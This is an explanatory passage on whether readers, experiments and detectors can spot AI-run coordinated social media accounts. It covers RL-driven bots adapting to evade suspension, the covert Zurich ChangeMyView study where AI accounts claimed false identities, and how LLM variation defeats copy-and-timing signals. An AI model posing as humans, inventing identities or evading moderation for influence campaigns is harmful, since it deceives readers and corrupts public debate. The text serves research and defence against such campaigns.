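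Checking whether an account goes quiet overnight works at much lower volumes. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) notes that automated accounts tend to post evenly around the clock, while people post little overnight. Suppose an account posts ten times a day at random hours. The chance that it posts nothing between midnight and six is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, on a given night and about two in a billion on all seven nights of a week. A week of visible history is therefore enough to show that such an account has no regular overnight break.

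Some readers do check whether an account's activity fits its claimed location. On Botometer's feedback form, 13.5% of the "cyborg" verdicts cited a mismatch with the account's supposed time zone or location. An account that claims to be run from Britain but is always silent during the British day and busy through the night is worth a second look, though a nurse on night shifts could show the same pattern. Normal hours are weak evidence that an account is genuine, because a posting schedule that skips the night is no harder to set up than one that includes it.

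At 40 words a minute, a person needs nearly four minutes to type a 150-word comment on a story, plus the time needed to read it. If such a comment appears 30 seconds after the story does, whoever posted it had the text ready or had a machine write it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time to the first comment on a Moltbook post was 55 seconds.

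A short, quick reply is much weaker evidence. When thousands of people are watching a debate, the fastest will tweet about a joke within seconds and look inhumanly quick. It is more telling when the same account is repeatedly the first to reply to stories, each time with a full paragraph. To notice that, a reader would have to see the exact posting times and remember the account's name.

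## Experiments in which people tried to spot AI accounts

A reader who repeatedly sees the same account can judge more than when it posts. They can look at its name and usually a picture, check whether its posts contradict one another, and ask it a question. If someone on the Mill Road thread asked Graham W which way his mother walks into town, a vague answer would be mildly suspicious. People who judge a single comment in an experiment have none of these clues.

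People in an online conversation are usually trying to find out what their neighbours think or to win an argument, and usually nobody has warned them that some accounts may be fake. Participants in an experiment nearly always know that they are looking for fakes, and some earn a bonus for finding them. We therefore can't tell from tests on single texts how well people judge accounts in conversation. They have more evidence to go on, which should help, but they pay less attention to whether an account is fake, which should hurt. Researchers have studied this on simulated feeds, private social networks and, in one case that caused an outcry, a real forum.

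### A profile and one post

*Are Deep Learning-Generated Social Media Profiles Indistinguishable from Real Profiles?* (Rossi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2022 test of 375 people using an imitation Twitter feed. Each person saw four profiles, drawn at random from nine real and nine generated ones. Each profile had a picture, a name, a handle and one post about the war in Ukraine. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the posts for the generated profiles, and an image generator made the faces. The real profiles mostly belonged to verified journalists, celebrities, pundits and politicians. Participants knew that some of the profiles were bots.

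Participants labelled 18.2% of the generated profiles and 20.3% of the real ones as bots, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so the label was no help in telling them apart. They judged about four in five profiles of both kinds to be human, and even the least convincing fake fooled more than 70% of the people who saw it. Yet 83% of participants agreed that the task had been easy. They found the posts slightly more suspicious than the pictures or names, equally so for real and generated profiles.

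The experiment used only eighteen profiles. All of them showed white men, because Rossi and colleagues wanted to keep gender and race from affecting the answers. A politician's careful wording may also sound more artificial than an ordinary person's. Rossi and colleagues expect people would do much better if they could see full profiles, but doubt that most would bother to check them.

### Four days on a private network

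In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) gave people much longer to spot AI accounts. At the University of Notre Dame, they set up a private server running Mastodon, social media software that anyone can host, and wrote ten personas interested in world politics. Some imitated known fake accounts, such as Jenna Abrams, a Russian creation whose stories reached mainstream American news outlets. Three LLMs (GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2) each played all ten personas, which made 30 bots. Students discussed the news with the bots and one another in three rounds of four days each. Some students took part twice, so the 36 completed surveys came from 26 people.

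After each round, participants looked at a list of accounts and ticked the ones they believed were bots. They classified only 42% of the accounts correctly. The list contained half of the bots and half of that round's human accounts, which meant 15 bots and 6 people in a round with about 12 people. Ticking every account would have scored 71% and ticking none would have scored 29%, so a score below 50% does not by itself show that participants did worse than guessing.

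Radivojevic and colleagues also report that bots that participants mistook for humans made up 55% of the results. The other figures in this table follow from that 55%, the 42% and the approximate make-up of the list.

| | Ticked as a bot | Not ticked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 16% | 55% | 71% |
| People | 3% | 26% | 29% |
| Total | 19% | 81% | 100% |

Someone who ticked 19% of the accounts at random would expect to get about 37% right (0.71 × 0.19 + 0.29 × 0.81), so the students' 42% is slightly better than chance. They ticked about 23% of the bots and 10% of the people, so a bot was a little over twice as likely to be ticked as a person, although rounding in the published figures makes this approximate. They scored poorly mainly because they ticked so few accounts.

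The task was harder because the human participants also played personas, with the same instructions as the bots, rather than posting as themselves. The accounts had names like "User1" and no pictures or descriptions. However, the bots had no memory of earlier conversations, and participants could look back through the discussion while they filled in the survey. They said they had noticed rigid, repetitive replies with perfect grammar, too many emojis and hashtags, and odd analogies.

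The choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. Radivojevic and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The three models' scores differed by about 0.05, while the personas' scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.59. Participants most often recognised a persona meant to post humorous, optimistic messages to young voters, and seldom recognised one presented as a freelance journalist who joked about influencers and punctuation. With only ten personas, it is hard to tell which traits made the difference. Behaviour may also matter. In three tests with 25 people each, *SimSpark* (2025) found that participants had trouble telling ordinary simulated accounts from real users, but readily recognised accounts whose social behaviour was abnormal.

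### Five days with bots that adapted

Kumar and colleagues ran a more recent experiment with bots that changed their behaviour to avoid suspension (*Reinforcement-Learning Based Covert Social Influence Operations*, 2025). La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues analysed how well the participants recognised the bots (*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, 2026). The experiment took place on DartPost, a social network built for research. Of its 305 accounts, 80 were bots, divided equally among four campaigns. One campaign promoted a wealth tax, and another promoted the view that genetically modified food is safe.

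A program trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, controlled each campaign. It decided when a bot should post, like, follow or stay quiet, and how positive its posts should be. The program earned rewards when people followed its bots or adopted the view they promoted, and lost rewards when an automatic detector suspended an account. It therefore adapted the bots' behaviour, and was trained to evade software rather than people. La Gatta and colleagues do not say what wrote the posts, so we can't treat the experiment as a test of LLM text.

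Kumar and colleagues recruited 225 Americans, but only 86 took an active part, and only 32 of those did so every day. Participants were supposed to spend at least half an hour a day on the network. Each evening they filled in a survey, in which they reported any accounts they suspected were bots. Accurate reports could earn them a bonus.

All five reports that participants made on the first day were wrong. They did better from the second day, but their results then stayed about the same until the end. Nobody told them which reports were right, so they had little to learn from. Users of ordinary social media also rarely find out whether their reports were right.

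Building bots doesn't seem to make people more confident that they can detect them. In Capture the Narrative, a four-week contest described by Vassar and colleagues, 108 teams from 18 Australian universities used LLM-driven bots to influence a fictional election. The voters were 4,000 AI-controlled "citizens", so the contest did not measure how well bots fool people. The students' median confidence in detecting bots was at the midpoint of a five-point scale both before and after the contest. Of the 69 students who answered a further question, 40% thought they could tell rival teams' bots from the AI citizens. Nobody tested whether they could, and Rossi and colleagues' study showed that finding the task easy is weak evidence of doing it well.

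La Gatta and colleagues found large differences between groups of participants on DartPost.

| Group | People | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 61 | 0.34 |
| 35 or over | 25 | 0.57 |
| Native English speakers | 49 | 0.52 |
| Other participants | 37 | 0.15 |
| Master's degree or higher | 72 | 0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree or lower | 14 | 0.54 |

All three differences are statistically significant. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that native speakers knew more about the American issues under discussion, and that highly educated participants looked for stereotypical signs such as poor grammar. Men and women did about equally well, and using Twitter or Reddit made no significant difference.

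The education result is less reliable than it looks. The scores can't be averages of individual scores, because the same 86 people would then average 0.41 when grouped by age and 0.15 when grouped by education. They make more sense if a group gets credit for a bot whenever any member reports it. In that case, the 72 people with master's degrees together found at most five bots, while the other 14 found at least 30. A few diligent reporters could produce such a gap, whatever their education.

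Participants who gave bots more of their likes and follows were also better at finding them. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that people learn how bots behave by interacting with them. But people who come across more bots may simply have more chances to report one.

### Pooling people's reports

A platform might make up for the weakness of individual reports by adding up reports from many users. La Gatta and colleagues give the share of bots among accounts that participants reported a given number of times.

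| Number of reports | Accounts | Share that were bots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 16.7% |
| One | 30 | 46.7% |
| Two | 19 | 63.2% |
| Four | 7 | 85.7% |

The figure for four reports is based on seven accounts, six of which were bots, so one more mistake would have reduced it to 71%. The share of bots also did not keep rising with the number of reports. In another part of the paper, where the counts differ slightly, only 61% of accounts with at least five reports were bots. Participants who report the same account may all be making the same mistake.

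Participants reported 42 of the 80 bots (53%) and 31 of the 86 active people (36%), a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Since nearly half of these 166 accounts were bots, a single report would have given a platform almost no help in telling bots from people. The accuracy figures in the paper fit this comparison. A single report seems to be good evidence across the whole network, where 26.2% of accounts were bots, but including every account flatters the participants. Of the 225 human accounts, 139 belonged to recruits who never took an active part, and few people would report an account that did nothing.

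Some of the bots may also have been idle, because each campaign started with five active bots and kept 15 in reserve to replace any that the detector suspended. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. If many of those were reserves that never posted, the ratio of 1.5 understates how well participants did.

When La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to reports from people who were better at finding bots, precision rose from 57.5% to 67.2%, while recall fell only from 52.5% to 51.3%. However, the weights came from the same reports they were meant to improve, so the gain is partly circular. A platform would need a record of how accurate each user's earlier reports had been. It would also have to deal with people who report accounts because they dislike the accounts' politics.

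Human reports can improve automatic detection, because people and software tended to suspect different accounts. A combination of detectors trained on data from the experiment had a precision of 83.1%. When La Gatta and colleagues added the human reports, precision rose to 87.1% and recall stayed at 67.5%.

### Whole threads instead of single accounts

Most of these experiments asked people about one account at a time. The DartPost bots belonged to four campaigns, but participants only had to say which accounts were bots, not which ones were working together. The students at Notre Dame had no coordinated group to find. None of these studies therefore measured whether readers can recognise a campaign hidden among real users.

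In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell real Reddit discussions from AI-written versions. They took discussions on everyday subjects such as food, health and sport, and had an LLM rewrite every comment while keeping the usernames, the order of replies and the approximate length of each comment. Participants saw the two threads side by side and chose the one they thought people had written. Across 1,205 choices, the 203 participants were right 61% of the time. They were right more often when GPT-4o had written the artificial thread (66%) than when Meta's Llama 3 70B had (56%).

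When people compare two threads side by side, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and 61% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of 0.61. People who saw only one thread at a time would probably do worse. If their impressions of each kind of thread followed bell curves of equal width, their best possible accuracy would be about 58%.

The threads had between 1 and 16 comments. Accuracy showed no significant trend with thread length, although longer threads should have been much easier if readers were good at noticing patterns across commenters. They may have relied mostly on evidence within individual comments. Readers did best with 8 comments and were close to chance with 16, perhaps because they got tired.

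Some participants noticed how the commenters behaved as a group. Bouleimen and colleagues examined the explanations of 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time. About a fifth mentioned conformity, a category covering commenters who lack personality and agree too much with one another. The models were not given individual characters to play, which may have made them more alike.

This still differs considerably from spotting a campaign. Every commenter in the artificial thread was an AI, and participants knew that one of the two threads was fake and could compare it with a real one. On Mill Road, half of the comments come from real people, and readers have no second thread they know is genuine.

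In "Bot or Not", a game made by Malmö University students with the security company Surfshark, players had 120 seconds to find bots among real comments. Digital Today reports that the 710 players found 71% of the bots in an argument about data centres but only 49% in one about women's rights.

### Readers who had no warning

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to know how persuasive LLMs are. The accounts posted comments written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The Decoder reported 1,783 comments, while an archive that the forum's moderators later released contains 1,532. The researchers tailored some comments to the age, gender, ethnicity and politics of the person being answered, which other LLMs had guessed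 from that person's past posts.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. Compared with human arguments on the forum, the comments were more confrontational, appealed to authority more, and relied more on outside sources than on experience. These differences are clear across 1,532 comments, but many real people argue that way too.

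The researchers told ChangeMyView's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI content. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the university formally warned the lead researcher. A guest on New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) said users were outraged at having been unwitting subjects and felt that AI had tainted a forum they took seriously.

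The Zurich researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. Willison, a software developer, quotes the moderators' answer that it is "not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects". Compromise is difficult because telling readers about the accounts would have changed how they behaved. People can consent to a study on a private network, as they did on DartPost, but they then know they are being studied, which makes the experiment less realistic.

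We don't know whether any of the forum's users could spot the AI accounts, because nobody asked them whether they had suspected anything, and there is no count of right and wrong guesses. The Decoder reports that the personalised AI went unnoticed. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, so whatever suspicions users had over four months did not expose it.

Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, also quotes the researchers' plan to check each comment before or shortly after it appeared and delete any that explicitly mentioned its AI origin. Readers therefore had less chance to see the most obvious mistakes. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the experiment for lacking controls for other bots and deleted posts, and notes that some of the users who answered the AI may have been LLMs themselves.

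Readers had little evidence of coordination to find. The archived comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so at most 17 threads contained more than one of them. To compare the accounts, a reader would have had to follow them from thread to thread.

Unannounced experiments usually measure influence, so they seldom show whether people can spot AI accounts. In *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2024), accounts running GPT-2 replied to 28,457 Twitter users over two weeks to interest them in the news, not to test whether they recognized the accounts as AI.

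### What a warning changes

The table compares the main experiments. Unless otherwise noted, percentages in the last column are the share of bots and the share of people that participants called bots.

| Study | Warned? | Share of fakes | Source of the text | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | Yes | Half | GPT-3 | Four profiles with one post each | 18% of bots, 20% of people |
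| Radivojevic and colleagues | Yes | About 71% of the accounts listed | GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat, Claude 2 | Four days | About 23% of bots, 10% of people |
| La Gatta and colleagues | Yes | 26% of all accounts | Not stated | Five days | 53% of bots, 36% of active people |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | Yes | One thread in each pair | GPT-4o, Llama 3 | Six pairs of threads, up to 16 comments each | 61% of choices correct |
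| Vassar and colleagues | Yes | Nearly all accounts | Various LLMs | Four weeks | Confidence only |
| Zurich experiment | No | Unknown | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 | Usually one comment per thread | Recognition not measured |

The studies differ in too many ways for us to rank them by how well people did. For example, the 53% for DartPost is the share of bots that at least one of 86 people reported, so individual participants found far fewer. None of the studies showed the same accounts to both warned and unwarned readers, which would be the direct way to measure the effect of a warning.

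A warning could make people examine accounts more carefully, which should help them tell bots from people. It could also make them more likely to call any account a bot. That change alone would lead them to catch more bots and accuse more real people, without making them better at telling the two apart.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 accounts in a discussion are bots, and a warned reader judges every account as accurately as the Notre Dame students did. The reader would correctly suspect about 23 bots and wrongly suspect about 90 people. Without a warning, a reader who judged equally well but wondered about only one account in ten would catch about two bots and wrongly suspect nine people. In this example, the warned reader finds ten times as many bots, but both readers wrongly suspect about four people for every bot they catch. The example assumes that unwarned readers wonder about accounts at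 random, though in practice they are more likely to suspect accounts they disagree with.

Labeling each automated account would give readers a much more precise warning. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda (2026) calls such labels essential for governing platforms, but someone running a covert campaign has a strong incentive to leave them off.

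## What a reader can infer when the signals weaken

Without labels, readers have to work out for themselves how likely a post is to belong to a campaign. Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine whatever signals they find. It uses odds, meaning the probability that the post belongs to a campaign divided by the probability that it doesn't:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

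Suppose one post in ten in a thread belongs to a campaign, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that copied text is 20 times as common among campaign posts as among others, synchronised timing is 5 times as common, and irrelevance is 3 times as common. All four numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The table adds the signals one at a time.

| Evidence so far | Assumed ratio of the new signal | Odds | Probability |
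|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Copied text | 20 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| Copied text and synchrony | 5 | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| Copied text, synchrony and irrelevance | 3 | 300 to 9 | 97% |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent both among campaign posts and among other posts, and they may well not be. If a residents' group emails its members a paragraph about Mill Road, the sincere copies will also arrive close together. At the extreme, if sincere copies are synchronised as often as a campaign's, synchrony adds no evidence once the reader has noticed the copying, and the final figure is 87%.

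Copying can also be much weaker evidence than this. If the ratio were at most about 1.5, as in the net neutrality consultation, rather than 20, the final figure would be no more than 71%.

If an operator has an LLM word every post separately, copying no longer distinguishes the campaign's posts from anyone else's, and the ratio for copying falls to about 1. A synchronised, irrelevant post then has odds of 15 to 9, or a probability of 62.5%. LLMs can also keep replies on topic, which leaves synchrony as the only signal. If synchrony disappears too, the reader has only the base rate to rely on.

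| Signals that are still informative | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, synchrony and irrelevance | 75% | 97% | 99% |
| Synchrony and irrelevance | 13% | 62.5% | 79% |
| Synchrony | 5% | 36% | 56% |
| None | 1% | 10% | 20% |

As the signals weaken, what a reader can infer depends increasingly on how common coordinated fake posting is, which readers don't know. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* (Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst) cites another estimate of about one in five, but that estimate also measures automation rather than coordinated campaigns.

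### False reassurance

Readers also draw conclusions from the absence of a signal. Suppose 60% of campaign posts and 3% of other posts used to be copies, which again gives a likelihood ratio of 20. An original post had a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.97, or 0.41. Finding that a post was original lowered the probability that it came from a campaign from 10% to 4.4%, so readers were right to be slightly less suspicious of it.

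The table shows what happens in a thread of 1,000 posts, 100 of them from a campaign, if campaigns copy no more than anyone else.

| | Campaign posts | Other posts | Campaign's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, in the past | 60 | 27 | 69% |
| Original, in the past | 40 | 873 | 4.4% |
| Copied, now | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Original, now | 97 | 873 | 10% |

A reader who still uses the old rule will expect about 42 of the 970 original posts to come from the campaign, but 97 do. The reader will also strongly suspect the 30 copied posts, although independent users wrote 27 of them.

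Checking more signals makes a reader's error worse if those signals no longer work. Suppose that 30% of campaign posts and 10% of others used to be irrelevant. A reader who found a post both original and relevant would have been right to put the probability that it came from the campaign at 3.4%. If neither signal now distinguishes campaign posts from others, the true probability is 10%, and a reader who still relies on both signals is further from it than someone who checks only for copying or checks nothing. Nobody can tell from the thread that the ratios have changed, because that would require knowing which posts belong to the campaign.

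Some readers confidently mistake AI-revised posts for human ones. In the LinkedIn-style experiment by Joos and colleagues, participants called 10.6% of the AI-revised posts "definitely human" but only 5.1% of the human posts "definitely AI". Overall, they labelled the AI-revised posts human about as often as AI. At the rates in this experiment, a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that a post involved AI should lower that estimate only to 6.6% after judging the post human.

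Labels can have a similar effect. Elmas describes an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan in which marking some content as AI-generated made the unmarked content nearby seem more authentic. Readers would be right to trust unmarked content more if labels covered most AI content, but a campaign that hides its use of AI would also benefit from the trust that honest labelling creates.

### What a general impression is worth

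Readers form an impression of a post even without a particular signal. Participants in Dawkins and colleagues' study correctly classified 61.2% of tweets when the AI ones came from a standard model, and 53.9% when they came from a model adapted to Twitter's style. To apply these figures to coordinated posting, we have to assume that readers are equally accurate on human and AI tweets, that AI wrote all of the campaign's posts, and that it wrote nobody else's. Under these assumptions, the likelihood ratio of an "AI" verdict is the accuracy divided by the error rate.

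For the standard model, the likelihood ratio is 0.612 ÷ 0.388, or 1.577, which raises the probability from 10% to 14.9%. For the adapted model, the ratio is 0.539 ÷ 0.461, or 1.169, which raises the probability from 10% to 11.5%.

The assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful, since Joos and colleagues' participants correctly identified 67.3% of human posts but only 43.0% of AI-revised ones. However, dropping it changes the result little. If readers caught 50% of the standard model's tweets and recognised 72.4% of the human ones, their average accuracy would still be 61.2%, and a verdict of "AI" would raise the probability to 17%. If the two figures were swapped, it would rise to 14%. The other two assumptions matter more, and neither holds on Mill Road, where the hired commenter types his own posts and Lena Ortiz uses a chatbot.

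Weak evidence can add up. If ten independent judgements of one account were all "AI", the combined ratios would be 1.577¹⁰, or about 95, for the standard model and 1.169¹⁰, or about 4.8, for the adapted one. The probabilities would be 91% and 35%. But even for an account run by the standard model, all ten judgements would be right less than 1% of the time. A split of six "AI" to four "human" is more typical. The four "human" judgements cancel four of the "AI" ones, leaving a probability of 22% for the standard model and 13% for the adapted one.

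Real judgements aren't independent either. If a reader judges ten posts by the same account, all ten may have the same quirks, and if they miss them once they will probably miss them again. Ten people may also make the same mistakes. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that people follow the same news, browse the same websites and have the same biases. Shared errors make people agree more without making them more accurate.

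People replying in public can also see earlier replies, so one accusation that an account is a bot may prompt another. One user in Assenmacher and colleagues' data received bot accusations from 983 different people. Such imitation may help explain why the number of accusers hardly predicted Botometer scores from 2017 on.

People who check an account on Botometer should be less likely to copy each other's suspicions, because they can't see who else has checked it. This may be one reason why Elmas found higher scores among accounts that several people checked on the same day. But many people may be reacting to the same popular post, and the number who suspect an account depends partly on how large its audience is. Accounts checked at least twice had a median of 2,608 followers, compared with 495 for those checked once.

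### The synthetic consensus argument

People often read a comment thread to find out what others think, and care less about who runs each account. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI campaigns can mislead these readers by creating a "synthetic consensus".

In this argument, one operator runs many AI personas that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue one aim while varying their tone and content. The personas promote the same position in different communities, in terms that suit each one, and add likes to make it look popular. Readers see it in several places, from people who seem to have nothing in common, and conclude that it has broad support. They then move their own opinions towards what their peers appear to believe. Some pass the position on, so real people end up promoting it alongside the personas.

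Such a campaign exploits the assumption that posters reached their judgements independently. The average of many people's judgements can be more accurate than an expert's because individual errors tend to cancel out, but errors from a single source don't.

A standard formula shows how much information a crowd loses. Treat each comment as an imprecise measurement of local opinion, with variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two comments. The average of *n* comments then has a variance of

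(σ² ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *m* independent comments has a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent comments:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation *r* | 5 comments | 50 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, fifty comments are worth about two independent ones, and adding more hardly helps, because the effective number of independent comments cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*. The correlations in the table are assumptions. Genuine comments are also somewhat correlated, since neighbours talk and read the same newspaper, so the comments wouldn't be fully independent even without a campaign.

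Real threads mix coordinated and independent comments. Suppose one operator wrote 20 of 50 comments and 30 independent residents wrote the rest. If the operator's comments are perfectly correlated with one another and the residents' comments are uncorrelated, a reader who gives all 50 equal weight gets about as much information as six independent comments would provide. A reader who could identify the operator's comments and ignore them would get the information in all 30 independent ones.

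Even this understates the damage, because the formula measures only the precision lost when a resident picked at random comments twenty times. The operator chose a side in advance, so all twenty comments also shift the average toward that side.

### Do readers count comments?

Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms recommend and moderate posts. Researchers have tested several steps of the argument separately, including whether people notice when a consensus comes from one source.

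Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles citing four different experts, and a second read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

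Compared with the third group, agreement was 15 points higher with four experts and 13 points higher with one expert cited four times. The 2-point difference was not significant. Most participants could identify the experts afterwards, and the result was the same among those who identified every one correctly, so they hadn't simply overlooked the names. In a second experiment, with student essays about a Swedish tax policy, the increases were 12 and 11 points.

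A shared source can deserve extra weight. If four journalists all consult the same expert, that expert may be unusually good. The experiments may therefore overstate how careless people are, though this doesn't excuse a reader who is fooled by a campaign.

Repetition also adds less to people's confidence as it continues. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten mock social media posts on one side of a debate about genetically modified crops. After four posts, confidence had risen by similar amounts whether the posts cited one expert or several. It then levelled off among people who kept seeing the same expert, but continued to rise among those who saw new ones.

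That result is encouraging for readers who can see the common source, but a coordinated campaign hides it. Fifty personas with different names, jobs and writing styles look much more like the case with different experts, where confidence kept rising, than the case where everyone cited the same expert. AI text generation makes this disguise easy to maintain.

Readers differ in how they respond to agreement among posts. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types* (Alister, Ransom and colleagues, 2024), 75 people each judged 60 claims, reading four posts by four different users about every claim. Nearly everyone shifted their views more when all four users agreed than when they split two against two. About a third responded to whether the users relied on separate sources, and a quarter of those people found a shared source more convincing. *How Convincing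 Is a Crowd?* had similar findings with 78 US adults and 60 claims, and many participants switched sides.

The type of claim also matters. Alister and colleagues found larger effects for claims with a knowable answer, such as whether a mayor had rescued a child from a fire, than for matters of preference. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports the same pattern when people heard from several AI agents. An agreeing majority changed opinions fastest on factual questions, while changes on questions of value were smaller and less consistent. On Mill Road, a false crowd might therefore be better at convincing readers that the station car park is full by ten than at persuading them to put drivers' convenience above children's safety.

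None of this shows that readers tally support for each side, but if they do, they seem to count posts more than people. Ransom, Perfors and Stephens (2021) found that the number of people on each side of an argument influenced beliefs, but the number of posts mattered most. Participants were largely insensitive to whether the posts made different points. If this holds in real threads, an operator may gain a good deal by posting more often, even with few personas and little variety.

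*Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants earned money for accurately estimating how many people saw a photographed dress as black and blue and how many saw it as white and gold. They read messages from people in both groups, some of which appeared up to six times. A repeated message carried no new information, because people's perception of the dress doesn't change, but repetition still gave one side more influence. Participants evidently relied on what they remembered of the feed. Ordinary readers, who aren't paid to estimate accurately, may form only a vague sense of which side has more support.

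A campaign may only need to give readers a vague sense of what the public thinks. Zerback and Töpfl, in *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, found that a few astroturfing comments were enough to shift what readers believed the public thought. This suggests that readers treat comments as examples of what people think, so three well-placed comments could have much of the effect of fifty. The study also tested three kinds of advance warning. Only the warning that rebutted the same arguments readers were about to see worked, and its effect was short-lived.

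The last step, from believing that a view is popular to adopting it, has less support outside the laboratory. Connor Desai and colleagues chose genetically modified crops as a topic because most adults have no strong opinion about them, and people are probably harder to move on subjects they care about. Schroeder and colleagues note that the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, though they think AI could overcome some of the limits of human-run operations. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still lists the effect of AI swarms on perceived consensus as something researchers need to test. The experiments make a synthetic consensus plausible, especially on unfamiliar factual questions, but they don't show how far it would change opinions in a real dispute.

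### The cost of distrusting everyone

Readers who can't tell posts apart have to treat them more or less alike. At the accuracy that Dawkins and colleagues measured for the adapted model, judging a post to be AI-written raises a reader's suspicion that it is fake from 10% to 11.5%, and judging it to be human-written lowers that suspicion to 8.7%. Suppose a reader ignores a post whenever the expected harm of believing a fake outweighs the expected loss from ignoring a sincere opinion. At 11.5%, the reader ignores the post if believing one fake is worse than ignoring 7.7 sincere posts. At 8.7%, the threshold is 10.5 sincere posts. Unless the reader's own trade-off falls between those two thresholds, they will either believe every post or ignore every post, however they judge each one.

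Ignoring everything guarantees that no campaign succeeds, but in a thread of 1,000 posts with 100 fakes, it also discards 900 sincere ones.

Some evidence suggests that readers become more distrustful in general. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less in places where they believe AI and human writing are mixed. Comment threads are now such places. According to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), suspecting automation can reduce trust between people whether or not anyone has used AI. These findings concern trust in particular texts and people, and don't measure how much sincere opinion readers ignore as a result.

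The evidence that people dismiss real users as bots is more direct. Assenmacher and colleagues collected Twitter replies containing the word "bot" and found that the yearly share accusing someone of being one averaged 17.4% before 2017 and 46.3% from 2017 on. The accusations also became much more abusive from 2015 onwards, while a comparison set of ordinary replies did not. Some of the targets were surely automated, but the word had also become a way to deny that an opponent was a person with an opinion, which partisan bias makes tempting.

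Software can also mistake real people for bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) examined hundreds of accounts that Botometer had flagged and found no social bots, which it defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate public opinion. Nearly all the flagged accounts belonged to real people, many with impressive academic or professional credentials. A broader definition of "bot" might have turned up a few, but a reader who trusted the scores would still have dismissed many real people. The finding also weakens studies that use Botometer scores to judge whether users' suspicions were right.

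Schroeder and colleagues expect some operators to welcome exposure, because learning about a campaign can confuse people as much as the campaign itself. Opponents can also discredit real users by calling them bots. Some people may retreat to private groups, which can be safer and better moderated but expose them to fewer opposing views. Others may rely on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, so ordinary people get less attention. Schroeder and colleagues add that a return to accountable news outlets could be a benefit. Most of these claims are predictions.

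In the Mill Road thread, a reader who trusted only established names would keep the bakery's comment and ignore the rest. This would exclude the hired man's three comments, but also the genuine ones from Lena Ortiz and millroad_mum. Genuine opinion in the thread favours the closure two to one, but this reader would see only the bakery's comment opposing it.

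## What documented campaigns show

Researchers and companies have been catching real AI-assisted campaigns since 2023, so predictions about them no longer rest on experiments alone. As far as the published accounts show, ordinary readers exposed none of the main cases.

### Refusals posted by mistake

ChatGPT turns down some requests with a stock message in which it calls itself an "AI language model." Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched nearly seven months of Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The phrase alone was poor evidence of a bot, since 76 of the 100 accounts they checked by hand seemed to belong to people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, one of them called fox8, and by following those links they found 1,140 accounts. Later detection studies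 used this "fox8" network as a test.

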